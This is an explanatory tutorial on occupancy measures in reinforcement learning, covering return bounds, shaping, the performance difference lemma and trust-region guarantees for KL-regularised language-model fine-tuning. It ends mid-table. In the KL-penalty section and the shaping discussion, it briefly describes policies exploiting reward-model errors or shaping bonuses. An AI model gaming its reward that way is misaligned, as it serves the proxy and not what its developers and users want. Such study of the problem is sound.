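# Occupancy measures in reinforcement learning: how policy visitation relates to reward, imitation and KL-regularised fine-tuning

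## Policies, rewards and the states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards for its actions. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The occupancy measure of a policy is a probability distribution over the situations the agent encounters and the actions it takes in them when it follows that policy. It usually gives earlier steps more weight than later ones.

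The occupancy measure matters because a policy's expected reward is the average reward under it. Any difference in expected reward between two policies therefore comes from how often they visit each state and take each action there. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, computed from the probabilities of single tokens (words or pieces of words). Small changes in those probabilities can add up to large changes in which texts the model produces, and the occupancy measure can be used to work out how large.

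### States, actions and return

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

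Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite, and it favours policies that reach a goal sooner. The discount can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the interaction lasts about 100 steps on average.

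The return J is the expected discounted reward, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write in normalised form:

J(π) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights on the time steps sum to one. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step therefore has a return of 1. Without the factor, its discounted return at γ = 0.99 would be 100.

The value V_π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under π, conventionally without the factor 1 − γ. The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. Their difference is the advantage, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

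### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure μ_π collects the discounted chances of finding the agent in state s taking action a, over all time steps:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Summing μ_π(s, a) over actions gives the state visitation distribution d_π(s), so μ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a | s). We can sample from μ_π by running the policy, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and recording the state and action at which the run stopped.

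That return is the average reward under this distribution takes two lines. Write the expectation in J as a sum over state-action pairs, then collect the terms that belong to each pair:

J(π) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a)

= Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

So return is linear in the occupancy measure. It is not linear in the policy, because the effect of an action probability at one step depends on the probabilities at all the steps around it. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of a course at EPFL in Lausanne, uses this to turn a non-convex problem over policies into a linear program over occupancy measures, part of a tradition that goes back to Manne's work in 1960. The program needs constraints, since an agent cannot visit states in any proportions it likes. Visits to a state must come from somewhere:

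d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Pr(s_0 = s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ_π(s′, a′)

The first term is the share from starting in s, and the second is the share from arriving there. Any non-negative μ that satisfies this equation in every state is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing μ(s, a) by d(s) recovers that policy. This fails only in states the policy never visits, where the occupancy measure carries no information about what the policy would do.

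Some papers, such as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. At γ = 0.99 the two versions differ by a factor of 100, so it is worth checking which one each paper uses before comparing bounds.

Training is on-policy when the learner's current policy produces the states it trains on. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this with off-policy methods, which learn about one policy from data that another policy generated. Off-policy training data follow the occupancy measure of the policy that generated them.

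### A running example

An agent is either "on task" or "off task". It starts on task and earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins there. Once off task, it earns nothing and never returns. Training is meant to stay near the reference policy π_ref, which leaves the task with probability 0.01 per step. A new policy π leaves with probability 0.02 per step. The discount factor is 0.99.

Write p for the probability of leaving. All on-task visits come from the start or from having been on task one step before, so the equation for visits becomes

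d(on) = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − p) d(on), and therefore d(on) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.503, for the reference policy and 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.336, for the new policy. Since the reward is 1 on task and 0 off task, these are also the returns.

| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving, per step | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| On-task visitation (= return) | 0.503 | 0.336 |
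| Off-task visitation | 0.497 | 0.664 |
| Value of the on-task state | 50.3 | 33.6 |

Under the reference policy, leaving the task and stopping the run are equally likely at each step, so about half of all runs stop while the agent is still on task. Under the new policy, leaving is twice as likely as stopping, so only about a third of runs stop with the agent on task. Changing a single action probability by one percentage point therefore reduces the return by a third.

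How much it lowers the return depends on the horizon. At γ = 0.9, where the agent can expect only ten steps, the same two policies would have returns of 0.917 and 0.847. Cevher's plots of occupancy in a grid world also show the starting point mattering less as γ rises.

The reference policy stays on task with probability 0.99 and leaves with probability 0.01. Staying is slightly better than average, with an advantage of about +0.5, while leaving is much worse than average, with an advantage of about −49.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages cancel, as they must.

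### Three measures of difference

Comparing policies requires some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Three recur in this subject. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q over the same outcomes x:

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|
- KL divergence: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x)

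Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and is at most 1. KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio P/Q over outcomes drawn from P. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between that ratio and 1 over outcomes drawn from Q. All three are zero when the distributions agree.

Of total variation, KL and chi-squared, chi-squared increases most sharply when a policy makes a rare action common. In the on-task state, the action probabilities are (0.98, 0.02) for the new policy and (0.99, 0.01) for the reference. Total variation is 0.01, KL (with natural logarithms) is about 0.0039, and chi-squared is about 0.0101. If the new policy instead leaves with probability 0.10, its excess over the reference is nine times as large. Total variation also grows ninefold, to 0.09, while KL grows about 37-fold, to 0.144,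 and chi-squared grows 81-fold, to 0.82.

KL and chi-squared are not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the first case changes the KL from 0.0039 to 0.0031. The version with the new policy first is called reverse KL. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its penalty is large where the new policy puts substantial probability on something that has low probability under the reference. If the reference gives an outcome probability zero and the new policy does not, KL and chi-squared are both infinite.

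### Text generation as a decision process

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y, one token at a time. This fits into the framework above in two ways, which differ in what counts as a state.

In the first, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. Murphy notes that this is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions don't influence later states. The return is the expected score r(x, y). The state visitation is the distribution of prompts, which comes from the dataset, so training can't change it and two policies can differ only in the actions they choose.

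In the second, each token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the transition appends the chosen token with certainty. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, π(y | x) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_{<t}), where y_{<t} is the tokens before position t. The reward typically arrives only when the model emits the token that ends the response.

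This second process forms a tree. From a given prompt, only one token sequence leads to each state, because the state is the sequence, so visitation is easy to work out. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of an opening token from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves all later token probabilities unchanged, it doubles the visits to every state that begins with that token. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which prefixes (partial responses) a model tends to reach and which next tokens it favours once it is there.

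Responses are finite and the reward comes at the end, so researchers often set the discount γ to 1, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes. But the factor 1 − γ is then zero, and the normalised definitions above no longer work. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving the positions in each response weights that sum to one, most simply 1/T for a response of T tokens. This still gives a probability distribution over prefixes and next tokens, though it weights short and long responses equally.

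Setting γ = 1 also makes the two descriptions reward the same things, but researchers have not always preferred it. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used γ = 0.95 as standard in its experiments. Switching to γ = 1 on a task built from film reviews left sentiment scores about the same but made the text noticeably less natural. Rafailov and colleagues note a remaining tension in the usual practice, where developers learn the reward for whole responses but optimise token by token.

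### The KL-regularised objective

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning commonly maximises expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ]

Here x is a prompt from the dataset and y is a response that π generates. The KL compares the two policies' distributions over whole responses. The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference, and at β = 0 only the reward remains. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this form of objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which reweights the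 reference policy's responses.

The main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward is rarely what the designers care about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. This output is a proxy for the true reward, and it is only trustworthy on text similar to the reward model's training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says the penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's outputs from drifting too far from that data. Without the penalty, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.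 The case for the penalty is weaker where a program can check the answer and the policy has to change a great deal. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on training a reasoning model on mathematics and code, describes a KL penalty as mostly a hindrance. For RLHF, though, Lambert describes the penalty as part of most implementations as of 2026.

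## How far two policies' rewards can differ

A penalty for leaving the reference policy protects the reward only if policies close to the reference earn similar returns. Since return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, we can compare two policies by subtracting one average from the other:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = Σ_{s,a} (μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a)) r(s, a)

Here μ_ref is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. The identity holds exactly for any two policies. Both occupancy measures sum to one, so the differences in brackets sum to zero, and adding a constant to the reward leaves the gap unchanged.

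In the running example, the agent that leaves its task twice as often has these visits:

| | Reference | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On task, stays | 0.4975 | 0.3289 | −0.1686 |
| On task, leaves | 0.0050 | 0.0067 | +0.0017 |
| Off task | 0.4975 | 0.6644 | +0.1669 |

The reward is 1 in the two on-task rows and 0 in the last, so the return changes by −0.1686 + 0.0017 = −0.1669.

In most problems nobody can fill in such a table, because there are too many states or the true reward is unknown. A designer may still know something general about the reward, such as its range, which is enough to bound the gap between the two policies' rewards.

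### Bounds from what is known about the reward

| Assumption about the reward | Largest possible change in return | Reward that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| Lies between m and M | (M − m) TV(μ_π, μ_ref) | M where π visits more often than the reference, m elsewhere |
| Standard deviation σ under the reference | σ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) | A constant plus a multiple of μ_π/μ_ref |
| Weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Length of the gap in average features | Weights that point along that gap |

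**Bounded range.** Let c be the midpoint between m and M. Subtracting c from the reward leaves the gap unchanged, and r − c is then never larger than (M − m)/2 in size. Therefore

|J(π) − J(π_ref)| ≤ Σ |μ_π − μ_ref| · |r − c| ≤ (M − m)/2 · Σ |μ_π − μ_ref| = (M − m) TV(μ_π, μ_ref)

No tighter bound follows from the range alone, because the reward in the table's last column attains this one. Swapping M and m in that reward gives the largest loss instead of the largest gain. In the running example, the total variation is 0.1686. The reward function that gives the new policy its largest loss is 1 for staying on task and 0 otherwise. The actual reward is also 1 on the step where the agent leaves, so the actual loss is slightly smaller.

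**Finite variance.** The range is a crude description of a reward that is nearly constant except in rare events. Suppose instead that the reward has standard deviation σ over state-action pairs drawn from μ_ref. Subtract the constant J(π_ref) from the reward, then multiply and divide by √μ_ref:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = Σ [√μ_ref (r − J(π_ref))] · [(μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the first bracket sum to σ², and those of the second sum to the chi-squared divergence, which gives the bound in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues use this step to prove their guarantee for flawed rewards. The bound is reached only when the two brackets are proportional, so the worst-case reward for a pair increases linearly with the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the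 reference's.

In the running example, σ is almost exactly 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.1137, so the bound is 0.169. It equals the total variation bound only because the example uses round numbers. The reward depends only on the state, so we can also compare state visitation alone, which Laidlaw and colleagues prove is valid for their own result. This lowers the bound to 0.167, which is the true loss.

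The two bounds give very different values if the reward is −1 on the step where the agent leaves the task and 0 everywhere else. The return then changes by only −0.0017. The reward's range is still 1, so the total variation bound is still 0.169. The reward's standard deviation has dropped to 0.071, which lowers the chi-squared bound to 0.024.

The chi-squared bound is looser than the total variation bound when the new policy makes a rare event much more common. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time on a state-action pair where the reference spends one millionth. That pair alone adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. With σ = 0.2 the chi-squared bound is then about 2, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1 because the difference can't exceed 1. The total variation may be as small as 0.01, which would give a bound of 0.01. Since total variation is at most ½√χ², the chi-squared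 bound can be tighter only when σ is below half the reward's range, which is the largest value σ can take. If the new policy visits a pair that the reference never visits, the chi-squared bound is infinite, because the variance under the reference places no limit on the reward there.

**Known features.** Sometimes designers know which quantities matter but not how to trade them off. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where the features might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of such features, r = w · φ, and let φ̄_π be the average feature vector under μ_π. Then

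J(π) − J(π_ref) = w · (φ̄_π − φ̄_ref)

If the weight vector has length at most 1, the gap is at most the length of φ̄_π − φ̄_ref. Abbeel and Ng use this bound to learn from an expert whose reward they don't know, without having to recover the expert's weights. In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far, then trains a policy for those weights. It stops when the expert's margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the policies found then matches the expert's average features to within ε, so its return is within ε of the expert's for every allowed weight vector.

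Matching expected features means matching far fewer numbers than matching the whole occupancy measure. "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" includes a test on a grid of 16,384 cells with only 64 features, and the number of demonstrations its theorem requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This approach assumes that the reward is linear in the features. If the true reward differs from w · φ by up to δ, the gap can grow by up to 2δ · TV(μ_π, μ_ref), by the same argument as for bounded rewards.

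A different limit on the weights gives a different measure of the feature gap. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) cap each weight's absolute value at 1, so the return gap is at most the sum of the absolute feature gaps. The return gap reaches this bound when each weight is +1 or −1, matching the sign of its feature gap. With one feature for every state-action pair, the bound is the total variation bound for rewards between −1 and 1.

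### Equal returns do not mean equal visits

The bounds show that policies with similar visitation have similar returns, but similar returns under any single reward do not imply similar visitation. Suppose the off-task state of the running example is split into an idle state and a harmful one, both with a reward of 0. One policy leaves the task for the idle state with probability 0.01 per step, and another leaves for the harmful state at the same rate. Both have a return of 0.503, but their state visitation distributions differ by a total variation of 0.497 because they spend their off-task time in different states. A second reward that subtracts 1 for each step in the harmful state would make their returns differ by 0.497.

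A policy's return under a single reward gives one linear equation on its occupancy measure, which many occupancy measures can satisfy. Identifying the occupancy measure requires returns under a rich class of rewards. If two policies' returns differ by at most ε under every reward between 0 and 1, then the total variation between their occupancy measures is at most ε, because the class includes a reward for which the difference in returns equals the total variation.

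Testing one state-action pair at a time gives a much weaker guarantee. If a reward of 1 on a single pair and 0 elsewhere gives a gap of at most ε for each of n pairs, the total variation is only guaranteed to be at most nε/2. Gaps of one millionth on each of a million pairs can add up to a total variation of 0.5. With feature-based rewards, a gap of zero for every allowed weight vector means that the average features agree, but the policies may still differ in anything the features leave out.

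If two policies earn the same expected reward under every reward function, their occupancy measures are identical and the policies agree in every state they visit.

### Shaping terms cancel

Some changes to the reward can't separate any two policies. Adding a constant is one, and potential-based shaping is a much larger family. Shaping means adding extra rewards for progress, so that an agent doesn't have to wait for a distant goal to learn whether it is doing well. The potential-based version assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over the first T steps, these extra rewards come to

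Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate term γ^t Φ(s_t) appears once with a plus sign, from the step that enters s_t, and once with a minus sign, from the step that leaves it. If Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows and only −Φ(s_0) remains. Shaping therefore changes the normalised return by −(1 − γ) E[Φ(s_0)]. The policy does not affect the starting state, so this shift is the same for every policy and cancels when policies are compared. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derives the same constant directly from the equation that visits must satisfy.

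In the running example, a potential of 10 for the on-task state and 0 for the off-task state lowers both returns by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, to 0.403 and 0.236, so the gap is still −0.167. But staying on task now earns 0.9 and leaving earns −9, so the range of rewards grows from 1 to 9.9, and the total variation bound grows with it. Before applying a bound, it is therefore worth choosing the shaping that makes the bound smallest.

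Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They proved that adding potential-based terms to the reward preserves the optimal policy, and that any other change, apart from rescaling by a positive factor or adding a constant, may fail to do so without further assumptions about the decision process. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to terms without this form. For example, an agent that receives a bonus for each step towards a goal, and no penalty for steps away, can keep collecting the bonus by walking back and forth. A potential-based term would penalise the steps back.

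For text generation with γ = 1, the extra rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with no discount on the final term. They cancel in comparisons between policies only if every finished response to a prompt has the same potential, and the simplest choice is zero.

### The performance difference lemma

One choice of potential is especially useful: the old policy's own value function. It leads to the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved in the form that most later work uses. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work of 1960. With the reference as the old policy, the lemma is

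J(π) − J(π_ref) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_ref(s, a)

The change in return is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford's version has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they also normalise the values and advantages.

The proof starts from a trajectory that the new policy generates. Telescoping with Φ = V_ref gives, for any such trajectory,

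Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) = V_ref(s_0) + Σ_t γ^t [r(s_t, a_t) + γV_ref(s_{t+1}) − V_ref(s_t)]

Averaging the square bracket over the next state, with s_t and a_t fixed, gives the advantage A_ref(s_t, a_t), because the reward plus γ times the average next value is Q_ref(s_t, a_t).

Now average over whole trajectories of the new policy. The left side becomes the new policy's expected discounted reward. The first term on the right becomes the old policy's expected discounted reward, since both start from the same distribution of states. Subtract it from both sides and multiply by 1 − γ:

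J(π) − J(π_ref) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t A_ref(s_t, a_t) ]

The right side has the same form as the return, with the advantage in place of the reward, so it is the average advantage under μ_π, which proves the lemma.

In the running example, the new policy's expected advantage on task is 0.98 × 0.4975 − 0.02 × 49.25, or about −0.497. Off task, the advantage is zero. The new policy is on task 0.336 of the time, so its overall expected advantage is 0.336 × (−0.497), or about −0.167, which matches the difference between the two policies' rewards.

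The telescoping step does not require V_ref to be a true value function. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) states the lemma for any comparison function, with r + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) in place of the advantage. The identity therefore stays exact when V is a neural network's rough estimate of the value, but it no longer relates two policies' returns.

The lemma also shows that if the new policy's expected advantage is non-negative in every state, the return can't fall, whatever the visitation weights d_π(s) are. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, point out that this explains why exact policy iteration works, because it picks the action with the largest advantage in every state. With estimated advantages and approximate policies, the expected advantage will usually be negative in some states, and whether the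 return rises or falls then depends on the weights.

### The surrogate objective

Those weights are awkward, because they depend on the policy that training is still looking for. The training data come from the old policy. The usual remedy is to keep the old visitation and change only the action probabilities:

L(π) = Σ_s d_ref(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_ref(s, a)

This is the surrogate objective for the change in return. In the running example it gives 0.503 × (−0.497) = −0.250, while the true change is −0.167. The surrogate overestimates the drop because it weights the new policy's extra departures by the time the old policy spent on task. The new policy spends less time on task, so it has fewer chances to leave.

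For small changes the surrogate is right. Write g(s) for the new policy's expected advantage in state s. The true change is the average of g under d_π, and the surrogate is its average under d_ref, so the error is

J(π) − J(π_ref) − L(π) = Σ_s (d_π(s) − d_ref(s)) g(s)

When the two policies coincide, g is zero in every state and the visitation gap is zero. A small change in the policy makes both factors small and their product smaller still. The surrogate is therefore correct to first order, meaning that its value and gradient at the old policy match those of the true change. Kakade and Langford show this for a new policy that, at each step, follows the old one with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. The return then changes by α times the other policy's surrogate, plus a remainder of order α².

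Varying the probability of leaving in the running example shows how fast the approximation fails. The reference probability is 0.01.

| New probability of leaving | True change | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.497 | +0.250 |
| 0.011 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| 0.02 | −0.167 | −0.250 |
| 0.06 | −0.358 | −1.250 |

The surrogate overstates the loss by 5% at 0.011 and by 50% at 0.02. At 0.06 it predicts a loss larger than the whole return, which is impossible. It also underestimates improvement, predicting only half the actual gain for the policy that never leaves.

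Schulman and colleagues note that matching gradients guarantee improvement for a small enough step but do not determine how small it must be. Achiam bounds the error by 2 max|g| times the total variation between the two state visitation distributions. Replacing 2 max|g| with the range of g gives 0.497 × 0.167 = 0.083 in the running example, which is exactly the error. Both versions still require a limit on how far visitation can move when action probabilities change.

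There is an exact formula that keeps the old visitation, but it moves the difficulty elsewhere. The version of the lemma in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* averages over the old policy's states, with the *new* policy's Q-values:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = Σ_s d_ref(s) Σ_a (π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)) Q_π(s, a)

In the running example, staying is worth about 33.2 more than leaving under the new policy, and 0.503 × (−0.01) × 33.2 is again −0.167. Achiam reaches the same conclusion from his bound, whose error vanishes with the new policy's value function. He adds that evaluating that function afresh for every candidate policy is impractical.

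Language-model training relies on the surrogate heavily. Systems often generate a batch of responses and then make several updates from it, so the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out the exact error for γ = 1 and a single reward R(y) at the end of the response. Let ρ_t be the ratio of the new to the old probability of token t. Averaging over responses y from the old policy,

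true change = E[ R(y) (Π_t ρ_t − 1) ], surrogate = E[ R(y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ]

The surrogate replaces a product of ratios with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 1% more likely, that sum is 1, so the surrogate gives the response twice its old probability. The true factor is 1.01^100, or about 2.7. With 1,000 such tokens, the surrogate gives a factor of 11, while the true factor is about 21,000.

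The old policy can be far from optimal even when the surrogate is near zero for every candidate policy. Small improvements depend on advantages in the states the old policy visits, but the distance to the optimum depends on advantages in the states an optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. Their example is a row of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. In a row of 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, so its experience contains almost no information about the goal's value.

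They also prove a limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest surrogate value that any policy can achieve, and let d_* be the state visitation of an optimal policy π_*. Then

J(π_*) − J(π_ref) ≤ ε · max_s d_*(s)/d_ref(s)

If the old policy visits every important state at least a tenth as often as the optimal policy does, the remaining gap is at most 10ε. If it almost never visits one of them, the ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the old policy's is very large, and a small ε guarantees very little. Kakade and Langford propose starting training runs from a broad spread of states, so that the data include states the current policy would seldom reach by itself.

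## How small changes in actions change where a policy goes

Fine-tuning penalties act on action probabilities, but a policy's return depends on where it goes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, connect the two with a bound that Achiam had first proved a year earlier. Let D be the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the reference visits:

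D = Σ_s d_ref(s) TV(π(· | s), π_ref(· | s))

The bound is then

Σ_s |d_π(s) − d_ref(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · D

The left side is twice the total variation between the state visitations, so TV(d_π, d_ref) ≤ γD/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 99D. If action probabilities change by one thousandth on average (D = 0.001), up to about a tenth of the visits can therefore move to different states.

The proof starts from the equation for visits. Write ρ for the distribution of starting states and P_π for the matrix of one-step transition probabilities when π chooses the actions. Then d_π = (1 − γ)ρ + γP_π d_π, and the same holds for the reference. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

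d_π − d_ref = γP_π(d_π − d_ref) + γ(P_π − P_ref)d_ref

The second-to-last term carries existing differences forward, and the last term is the new difference that one step of the changed policy creates. If x is the sum over states of the absolute values on the left side, the carried-forward term adds at most γx, because a transition matrix only moves probability around and can't increase the total difference. The new term adds at most 2γD, because differences between action probabilities can't grow when the environment turns actions into next states. So x ≤ γx + 2γD, which rearranges to the bound.

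The occupancy measure also includes the action taken, which adds at most D to the total variation, so TV(μ_π, μ_ref) ≤ D/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the return also changes by at most D/(1 − γ).

In the running example, the two policies' action probabilities differ by 0.01 on task and not at all off task. The reference is on task 0.503 of the time, so D is 0.0050 and the bound on the shift in state visitation is 0.497. The actual shift is 0.167. The bound holds for any two policies, so we can swap them and average over the new policy's states, which lowers the bound to 0.332.

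### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

We can get the same bound by running the two policies side by side with shared random numbers, a technique called coupling. In each state, we can draw the two actions so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the action distributions. As long as the actions agree, both runs visit the same states. If we stop both runs with probability 1 − γ after each step, they can stop in different states only if their actions differed at some earlier step, which has probability at most γD/(1 − γ). Schulman and colleagues also used a coupling argument for their guarantee.

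This argument treats every disagreement as permanent, which is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong:

| Reference policy and new policy | D | Bound on visitation shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with probability 0.01; never leaves | 0.0050 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Leaves with probability 0.01; leaves with probability 0.02 | 0.0050 | 0.497 | 0.167 |
| As above, but an off-task agent returns with probability 0.5 per step | 0.0098 | 0.971 | 0.019 |

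When the new policy never leaves the task, the bound is exact, because the two runs can never be in the same state again once the reference run has left. When the new policy leaves twice as often as the reference, its run sometimes leaves first, but the reference run often leaves later, and both are then in the same state again. In the last row, the agent soon returns to the task under either policy, and the bound is about 50 times too large.

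The gap widens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the actual shift in the last row is still 0.019, but the bound is 9.8, well above the maximum possible total variation of 1. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that the usual guarantees become infinitely weak in this limit, while in experiments trust-region algorithms work best with γ close to 1.

In such problems, how much a deviation changes visitation depends on how quickly its effects fade. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) studies this using Kemeny's constant, which is roughly the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn from the long-run distribution. For n states, the constant is at most 1 + (n − 1)/(1 − λ), where λ is the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. For the new policy in the last row, λ is 0.48 and the bound is 2.9 steps, however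 close γ is to 1. In text generation, the effects of a deviation do not fade in this way, because every later state contains all earlier tokens.

### The trust-region guarantee

The error of the surrogate objective L(π) is at most max|g|, the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state, times the summed difference in visitation. Inserting the bound on that difference gives

J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ L(π) − 2γ/(1 − γ) · max|g| · D

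If the right side is positive, the new policy is better than the old one. A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be reliable.

The penalty is quadratic in the size of the policy change. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Then D is at most α, and max|g| is at most 2α max|A|, where A is the advantage, so the penalty is at most 4γα² max|A|/(1 − γ). This is the earlier guarantee of Schulman and colleagues, in normalised units. With rewards between 0 and 1, an advantage can be as large as the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty can grow with the square of the horizon. If the horizon doubles, α must be halved to keep the same guarantee.

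Suppose the agent in the running example lowers its probability of leaving by z. The surrogate gain is about 25z and the penalty about 4,950z², so improvement is guaranteed only for z below 0.005, and the largest guaranteed gain is about 0.03. Never leaving the task would gain 0.497, but the surrogate gain there is 0.250 and the penalty is 0.495, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a loss.

Schulman and colleagues found the theoretical penalty too strict to allow useful steps in practice, so they limited the average KL between the policies' action distributions instead. This worked about as well as limiting the maximum. Achiam and colleagues partly justify that choice, because their visitation bound needs only an average, although max|g| is still a maximum over all states.

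Replacing total variation with KL also loosens the result. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). For the on-task actions in the running example, that bound is 0.044, while the true total variation is 0.01. The bound on the visitation shift then rises from 0.497 to 3.1, which is too large to be useful.

### Longer responses

For text generation with γ = 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is infinite, and the response length T takes its place. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the policy that generated the responses with the policy in training, for responses of thousands of tokens. Let ε and δ be the largest total variation and the largest KL between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context (the prompt plus the tokens so far). Let W and K be the total variation and the KL between their distributions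 over whole responses.

Their context-shift lemma limits how far the distributions over contexts can differ at position t. The total variation is at most the smallest of

1, (t − 1)ε, √((t − 1)δ/2), W, √(K/2)

The term (t − 1)ε comes from the same coupling argument, with one chance to disagree per earlier token. The term with δ follows from the KL between two distributions over prefixes being the sum of the expected token KLs, so it is at most (t − 1)δ. Because Pinsker's inequality is applied after adding up the KLs, instead of at every token, this term grows with the square root of the length. The terms W and √(K/2) apply at every position because a prefix is part of a response, so the distributions over prefixes can't differ more than the distributions over whole responses.

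With a per-token KL of 0.0001, the coupling term reaches 1 after about 140 tokens, while the square-root term is only 0.45 after 4,096 tokens.

To bound the surrogate's error, Li and colleagues multiply the context shift at each position by a limit on the expected advantage there and add up the positions. They calculate the results for T = 4,096, δ = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1:

| Limit on the context shift | Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value |
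|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling (the classical bound) | T(T − 1)δ | T² | 1,677 |
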